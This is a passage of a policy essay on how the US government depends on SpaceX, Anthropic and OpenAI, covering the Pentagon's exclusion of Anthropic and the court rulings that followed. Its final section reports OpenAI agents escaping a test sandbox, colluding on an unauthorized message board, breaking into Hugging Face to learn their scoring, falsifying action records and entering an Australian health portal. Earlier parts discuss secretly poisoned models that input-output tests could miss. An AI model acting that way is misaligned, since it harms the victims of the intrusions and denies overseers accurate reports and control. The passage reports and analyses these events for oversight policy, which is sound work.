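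Cancelling contracts would also be a strange way to stop a coup, since prosecutors could charge Musk and leave SpaceX running under its other managers. But Musk's threat to decommission Dragon shows that a chief executive who expects arrest could order the service to stop first. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, so it is unknown whether SpaceX's engineers would have obeyed.

Musk also had reason to back down, because losing government work would have hurt SpaceX. The US government was the company's largest customer in 2025 and paid it around $4 billion, according to *How SpaceX Became Embedded in America's War Machine*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a 2026 Wall Street Journal article. Musk had predicted total revenue of about $15.5 billion for that year. Each side could badly damage the other, and both backed down.

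### The search for substitutes

Within days of the Dragon threat, the Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials were urging rivals, including Blue Origin, Rocket Lab and Stoke Space, to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster. The Pentagon was also considering a smaller role for SpaceX in Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. Eighteen months later, the alternatives to SpaceX were in poor shape.

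ULA's Vulcan was the most important of them, because ULA and SpaceX were the only companies with rockets certified for the most sensitive military launches. On 12 February 2026 a Vulcan booster nozzle failed for the second time in four flights. The rocket still reached orbit, but the Space Force stopped using it. By October it had moved six launches from Vulcan to SpaceX, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026). ULA would get later launches in exchange, so it nominally kept its share. Vulcan flew again on 15 November, carrying 40 Amazon satellites, but failed to reach orbit. *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (Smith, 2026) calls this the first total failure in ULA's history.

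ULA could not fall back on its older rockets. It had retired the Delta IV in 2024, and Boeing had reserved the last six Atlas Vs for Starliner. The other candidates were further behind.

| Rocket | Company | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | ULA | Grounded again after the November failure |
| New Glenn | Blue Origin | Exploded in May on the company's only Florida launchpad; no flights expected before 2027 |
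| Neutron | Rocket Lab | First flight delayed to 2027 |
| Terran R | Relativity Space | No public date for a first flight |

In July the Space Force had made two more start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity's government arm, eligible to compete for launches, though eligibility does not mean they have a working rocket (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*). According to *Ракета Falcon 9 уходит, а замены нет* (2026), a Russian summary of Politico's reporting, a new company must prove its rocket before it can win military launch contracts, while commercial customers can buy places on rockets that have never flown, so a rocket's early flights may already be full by the time it qualifies.

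NASA had little more success in finding another way to fly its crews. In November 2025 it cut its firm order for Starliner flights from six to four and decided that the next one would carry only cargo. Dreier (2026) reports in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure*, a Planetary Society article, that SpaceX will wind down Crew Dragon and that NASA will have to rely on Starliner for trips to low Earth orbit after 2030. Musk will be retiring the capsule for business reasons rather than because of a quarrel.

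SpaceX is also replacing Falcon 9, the rocket that most military satellites now use, with the much larger Starship. Many of those satellites do not fit Starship, whose release mechanism SpaceX designed for its own Starlink satellites. *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026), relaying Politico, reports that the Space Force recently tried to book rides for three future missions. SpaceX declined, and no other company offered to fly them. A Space Force general said he was not worried about being able to fly any mission and expected new providers to ease the problem. Dreier thinks SpaceX will keep some Falcon rockets for the government, but is unsure how many or for how long.

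The refusal is more informative about dependence than the 2025 quarrel, because it happened without any need for anger. SpaceX had more profitable uses for its rockets. The government can still use the Defense Production Act to demand priority for defence orders, which could help it obtain Falcon flights while SpaceX still makes the rocket. But a priority order cannot make Vulcan reliable, and it would be awkward to use against a company whose goodwill the Space Force needs for dozens of other launches.

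The Pentagon meanwhile gave SpaceX more work. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded it $2.3 billion for a military communications network and $4.2 billion for satellites that track missiles and aircraft. People who spoke to the Journal said the request for the tracking satellites closely matched what SpaceX had already proposed. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink defended the choice to senators, saying some programmes could not wait for more companies to contribute. He may well be right about the urgency, but each such decision makes it harder to find another supplier.

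### Starlink and the attack near Crimea, 2022

SpaceX had already affected a war by refusing a request. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink after the Russian invasion of February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, and they lost their connection on the way.

Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told his engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there to switch off. Ukrainian officials had asked him to extend it to Sevastopol, and he had refused because he thought it would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction and explained that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought coverage reached Crimea. The Washington Post, which had printed an extract, also corrected it.

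Musk later said that American sanctions on Russia barred him from providing service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have turned it on if President Joe Biden had directed him to. Biden gave no such directive. The corrected story is therefore milder than the original, but Musk still made the decision himself. Reuters reported in July 2025 that later in September 2022 he had also ordered engineers to cut existing coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive around Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

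The US military had no contract covering Starlink in Ukraine at the time, so Musk had no contractual obligation to it. The Pentagon signed one in 2023. That September, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the armed forces needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in wartime. Contracts can provide such assurances when a supplier is reluctant, but they would offer little protection against an owner who had decided to break the law.

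### The security-clearance reviews

Musk held a top-secret clearance, which required him to report foreign contacts and certain personal conduct. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that he and SpaceX had repeatedly failed to meet these requirements, including by not giving details of his meetings with foreign leaders. The Defense Department's inspector general, the Air Force and the Pentagon's intelligence office had each opened a review that year. No agency had accused him of disclosing secrets.

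The Air Force had refused Elon Musk access to some of its most secret programmes. SpaceX kept working on classified projects through employees who had the necessary clearances, so officials could restrict the owner without losing the company's services. An agency suspicious of a lab's chief executive could try the same with little difficulty, although an owner without access can still dismiss employees who have it.

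The reviews seem to have had no public result. Trump dismissed the inspector general, along with many others, in January 2025, while Musk was working in the White House. There is no evidence that he did so to protect Musk, but the dismissal shows that Musk's most powerful ally could remove the official in charge of the review.

### The merger with xAI

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in a deal that reportedly valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion. The Pentagon had recently agreed to add xAI's Grok models to its systems. Musk now controls both a frontier lab and the company that serves as the military's main launch provider, runs a communications network its forces use, and builds its newest spy satellites.

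Grok would be fairly easy to replace, because other labs sell comparable models. Since the merger, however, a dispute over Grok could also put the rockets at risk. In the earlier example, an agency that would lose 2 units by switching to another lab acted once it thought a plot was 4% likely. If it also expected to lose launches and satellites worth 30 units, it would wait until the probability reached 64%. A second supplier of AI models lowers this threshold only if the agency can act against the lab without provoking the rest of the company.

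The government also has more ways to put pressure on a larger company, and other shareholders would stand to lose a lot if Musk carried out a threat. But the AI business has given SpaceX another reason to keep its rockets for itself. Dreier reports that the company wants to use Starship to put AI data centres into orbit as fast as possible, which would leave less room for the Space Force's satellites.

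## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, 2026

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the AI models of Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, although the armed forces relied on them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2025, by contrast, officials in the same administration had reportedly decided that most of SpaceX's contracts were too important to cancel.

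### What the Pentagon relied on

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), and for a time Claude was the only frontier model there. Claude also ran inside Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help commanders find targets.

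Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, described the company's relationship with the Pentagon in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. National security staff had their own versions of the company's model, called Claude Gov, from March 2025, and in July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk in Anthropic's products before March 2026.

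### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

AI companies' contracts often forbid certain uses of their models. Anthropic placed fewer restrictions on the Pentagon than on its ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding on each attack.

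In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from December until early March. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so he could not make an exception for Anthropic without breaking his own policy.

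The dispute worsened over Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, Claude's competence or something else. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

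Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of whom would ever hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

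Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it. But each threat matches one of the two arguments about dependence. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant taking control of a supplier the state could not do without, while a designation made sense only if the state could manage without it. It is unsettled whether the act can force a company to change its terms of sale as well as give defence orders priority. Hegseth never invoked the act, so the dispute did not bring that question before a court.

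Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before Hegseth's deadline. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time. Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, announced the designation, and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws.

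### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's argument is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. As an example, Michael swore that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either restriction. A commander under attack would reasonably object to that. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the company may have meant the offer as flexibility.

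Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Both are reasonable positions for parties to a contract. The difficulty is who decides what counts as lawful. A lab that agrees to all lawful uses may have to rely on assurances like the one the White House counsel gave telephone companies in 2004. But a lab that keeps its own list of forbidden uses lets a chief executive whom voters cannot remove override officials who are accountable to them.

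These arguments would justify the Pentagon in buying from another supplier, but they are a much weaker justification for forbidding contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to impose that ban.

### What a supplier can do to a model after delivery

Michael set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

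Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two of its executives, which the government did not rebut. Once a Claude Gov model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic faces these limits:

- It cannot see what the department asks the model. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot interfere.
- It cannot alter the model, which stays exactly as delivered. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department approves it.
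- It cannot switch the model off.
- It has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which is only a contract.

The commercial version of Claude gives its users less protection than Claude Gov, because Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that the commercial version refused some of its requests, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A police force or ministry that depended on a lab's ordinary commercial service could therefore lose it much faster than the Pentagon could lose Claude Gov.

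On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he had dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. From then on the government argued that AI models are opaque, so Anthropic could secretly poison a future version and the department might not notice.

This concern is serious. The department and its cloud providers test a new model by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with earlier results and human responses. These tests cover only inputs and outputs, so they could miss even the simple secret loyalties that Kwon and colleagues describe. But the department decides when to install a new version and could keep the old one while it investigated. The concern also applies to every lab. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier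 than any other black-box model, and said the difference was trust.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each of the two laws has its own route for appeals. Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly every claim five months later.

One of the laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252, allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier if "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about hidden flaws in equipment from a global supply chain. Lin concluded that it covers secret attacks but not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

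She also concluded that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for criticizing it. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute had reached the press, and they announced the ban the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

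The procedure was also poor. Before excluding a supplier, the Defense Secretary must consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Lin found no sign that Hegseth had done either. The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. An official in that position has a stake in the outcome, as AT&T did when it assessed the cost of its own breakup, so he is a bad judge of whether the company is dangerous.

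Lin rejected Anthropic's claim, based on *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Anthropic challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI in wartime.

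The same judges ruled 2–1 for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

The case concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whether or not Anthropic means harm. In passages that RedState quotes, he accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but called the manipulation a "certainty".

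Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory update it, so Katsas did not need to find that the company could access a delivered model. The judges also pointed to Anthropic's past refusals of government requests, although the company had since resolved them. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, the Pentagon reasonably feared that a defence system might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes this passage and Henderson's dissent.

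Henderson objected that Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company openly building safety limits into its product. She warned that under the ruling a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
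| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Serious enough to matter | Harmless, because the decision would have been the same |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

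The courts could reach different results because the laws are worded differently, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Both views may be partly right. Lin was reviewing a ban that covered agencies that don't fight wars and a boycott that extended to contractors' private business, and concerns about reliability in combat don't explain either measure. The D.C. Circuit was considering only the Pentagon's own supply chain, where a dispute over what Claude may do in an operation is a plausible reason to want another product.

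The majority's best argument is that a weapon that refuses to fire endangers soldiers whatever its maker intended. But every supplier designs limits into its products, and a definition of manipulation that covers all of those limits could reach almost any contractor. The government's positions in the two courts were also hard to reconcile. The majority accepted that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term. In a California filing, however, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of" the department's contractual rights. On that view, agreeing to the term would not have removed the risk.

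On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that the majority ignored the court's own precedents on fair process. In August the same court had held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai and let it respond before listing it as a Chinese military company.

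Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and other former security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

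For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under section 3252 and the related orders to other agencies, but the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its own systems and direct contractors to stop using it in defence work. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), a contractor has no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells it to in writing.

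### How long it took to leave

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". By 3 March the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal had told teams to pause work that used Claude. The health department told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it was still working out how much it relied on Claude after the order to drop it.

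The Pentagon moved far more slowly. On 5 March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Mondaq's account, published after the September ruling, gives a deadline of 30 September for ending all Anthropic-related work, which suggests that the removal was unfinished when the 180 days ran out.

Office staff can easily switch from one chatbot to another, but a targeting system such as Maven was probably much harder to move, because it needs new integration, testing and training before commanders can trust it. American forces were also using advanced AI tools to fight Iran that spring (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, 2026), so commanders had little time to change software. Michael has criticized the department's earlier reliance on a single model.

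The department could take six months over the transition because Anthropic could not switch off the models it had already delivered. NASA, by contrast, would have lost the use of Dragon if Musk had carried out his threat to decommission it. An army with a working copy of a model can keep using it after a dispute and loses only later improvements. This lowers C, what the government loses by acting against its supplier, at least until the old model falls too far behind. Anthropic had also offered to help with the transition, whereas a hostile lab might withdraw its engineers.

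The exclusion cost Anthropic money too. Before Lin's injunction, one of its partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than a hundred corporate customers asked what the ban meant for them. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government answered that the company's revenue and valuation had continued to rise, but most of that growth came while the injunction was in force.

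### The government's interest in Mythos

On 7 April, five weeks after Hegseth signed the designations, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used a new model, Mythos, to help defend software against hackers. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA were beginning to deploy it.

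The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing another. Lin took the government's interest as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. Lin is probably right, but the government may instead have feared that a system would fail in combat. That fear hardly applies to a model that finds flaws in software, because it can refuse a task without putting soldiers in danger.

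The episode also supports jhallard's point that cyber operations need the best available model. Officials could replace Claude in other work, but they went back to Anthropic soon after excluding it, when it produced a model unusually capable in cybersecurity. If one lab moved far ahead in every field, officials might never exclude it.

### How far the precedent reaches

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic but acted against it within a week of the February meeting. This is stronger evidence than anything in the SpaceX case that dependence does not protect a supplier. The availability of substitutes probably explains much of the difference between the cases. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, whereas NASA had no substitute for Dragon. The cases also differ in other ways, such as Musk's retreat and his earlier place in the administration, so the comparison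 can't show how much substitutes mattered.

The government did not have to detect anything, because Anthropic stated its position in emails, in person and in public. The dispute was also about the Pentagon's own authority, so officials had no temptation to leave it to someone else. A chief executive planning a power grab would instead accept "all lawful uses", stay on good terms with the president and keep any secret loyalty out of the contract. Michael counted public criticism as a sign of danger, and by that standard this executive's company would have looked like a safer supplier than Anthropic.

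Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and in a leaked memo to staff Amodei blamed its treatment partly on its failure to support Trump. Amodei was not a neutral observer, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to a rival. Even so, the case shows only how the administration treated a lab it disliked, and officials might not move as quickly against a lab whose leaders were friends of the president.

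Excluding a company is also a limited intervention. The Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but the company kept its models, its data centres, its staff and most of its customers. As in SpaceX's case, losing government contracts would not by itself stop a company's leaders if they were plotting to seize power. The designation would mainly protect the department's own systems from models it did not trust.

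Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, an official who suspected a plot could remove a lab's models without proving a bad motive, and in urgent cases without first notifying the lab. But a president could use the same power against a lab that refused to help him. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, both of which a president planning the kind of coup Forethought describes would want.

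## Government responses when labs' AI agents broke into other systems, 2026

In June and July 2026, while the Pentagon was phasing out Claude, OpenAI agents broke into an Australian government portal and another company's systems. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to break in. American officials responded by opening inquiries and signing a voluntary agreement with the labs, and the Pentagon began offering ChatGPT to its staff.

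### The intrusions

OpenAI disclosed in late July that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an independent assessment on 26 August. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarizes its findings. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some records of their actions, though METR considered the falsification small in scale.

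On 18 June another OpenAI model under test had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When it could not find the figures, it got into non-public parts of the system, ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

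In late September OpenAI also disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said the models saw only public information and did not compromise the sites, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions breaches by Anthropic and Meta. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. In October one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

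### ChatGPT joins the Pentagon's platform

The Pentagon widened its use of OpenAI's models after the attack. On 31 August, five days after METR's assessment, it added ChatGPT Mil, a version for the armed forces, to its GenAI.mil platform, which handles sensitive but unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration. xAI's Grok joined the same day, and Google's Gemini was already there. More than 1.7 million of a workforce of over 3 million had used the platform in nine months, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

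*OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported in June that the launch was only weeks away, but it came late. The Hugging Face attack may have delayed it, though no official has said so, and the months of security testing described in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) could explain the delay without it. A former defence official said such testing involves the NSA, so an intelligence agency probably helped to clear the product. News coverage after July reports no suspension or review of OpenAI's models by the Pentagon or any intelligence agency, although a classified review could have stayed secret.

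Dependence does not explain this decision well. The platform already had Gemini, so officials could easily have postponed adding ChatGPT. A Pentagon official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that the department wanted to avoid being locked in to one vendor. More likely, officials didn't connect the attack with the product they were buying. OpenAI had said that the attack came mainly from an internal research model it did not intend to release. But the same company trains and supervises both, and Emil Michael's warning that Anthropic might secretly alter a model applies equally to OpenAI. The Pentagon treated Anthropic more harshly for refusing a contract term than it treated OpenAI for losing control of its agents.

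GenAI.mil is also becoming harder to give up. The Navy ordered its organizations to move to it by 30 April. The department told Congress in May that nine writers at an army corps had used it to produce a complete set of exercise orders in six weeks, which normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Staff who work this way will come to depend on the platform, but not necessarily on any one lab, as long as the Pentagon keeps several models on it.

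### Letters from the Senate

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September with 16 questions, asking for answers and documents by 1 October. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* quotes him calling OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting the agents' behaviour.

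METR's assessment does not establish whether OpenAI knew. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company but did not try to determine when it became aware of the problem. METR mostly examined a single week in July, though agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. Hawley also complained that the researchers could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

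Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess OpenAI's models. According to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, a spokesperson replied to Van Hollen and Senator Josh Hawley that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. A senator's letter cannot compel an answer, although a committee can follow it with a subpoena. Hawley's inquiry still matters because he belongs to the president's party and the president cannot fire him.

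### The White House Accord of 29 September

By September Trump was under pressure to regulate AI but did not want to. He wrote on social media that he would "only encourage AI" and that the Justice Department and other law-enforcement bodies could "rein things in if we have to". On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and in an executive order the same day he directed agencies to use it where the law allows.

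The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), in a conservative outlet, quotes most of its terms. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
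3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later.

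The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. The FTC can sue companies for deceptive practices, and a firm that publicly promises audits and doesn't carry them out may be deceiving its customers. Nobody has tested this argument on the accord.

The accord would be of little use against a lab's own leaders. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government about a breach. A chief executive who controlled the board could ignore the warning. The outside auditor would be the best protection, but the company would be its client, and METR's six days at OpenAI suggest how much a company can limit what a visitor sees.

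### The FTC inquiry

On 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not start the inquiry, though it probably made it more urgent. Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters, describes the inquiry as the first American enforcement action to deal directly with autonomous agents. It also lists METR among the organizations covered, presumably because METR holds evidence.

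The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October and confirmed this to CBS News, whose *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the demands. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the subpoenas. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency also plans to question senior executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that a developer who tells an agent to do something should answer for the result, just as a person answers for how he uses a tool.

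The FTC's subpoenas are the strongest response in the United States, because the companies must comply or fight them in court. They also count against the idea that political favour protects a lab from any inquiry, since the FTC demanded the same kind of records from OpenAI as from Anthropic, which the administration had been trying to exclude.

However, the agency's powers only partly fit these events. It protects consumers, but the known victims were a technology company and several governments. It can sue a lab over unfair or deceptive practices, but a search for evidence that executives were abusing their AI agents would need criminal investigators. The inquiry also depends on Trump's tolerance, since he can dismiss commissioners at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*. For now the inquiry suits his policy, because he has cited existing agencies as a reason not to pass new laws.

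State prosecutors do not depend on frontier labs the way national security agencies do. In mid-October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, but over young users' safety and mental health rather than the intrusions.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The other leaders include Ferguson, Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

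The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing a Wall Street Journal account of the charter, says it will also review how companies report breaches and hacks to the government. It may recommend ways to strengthen the federal response, but only under existing legal authority.

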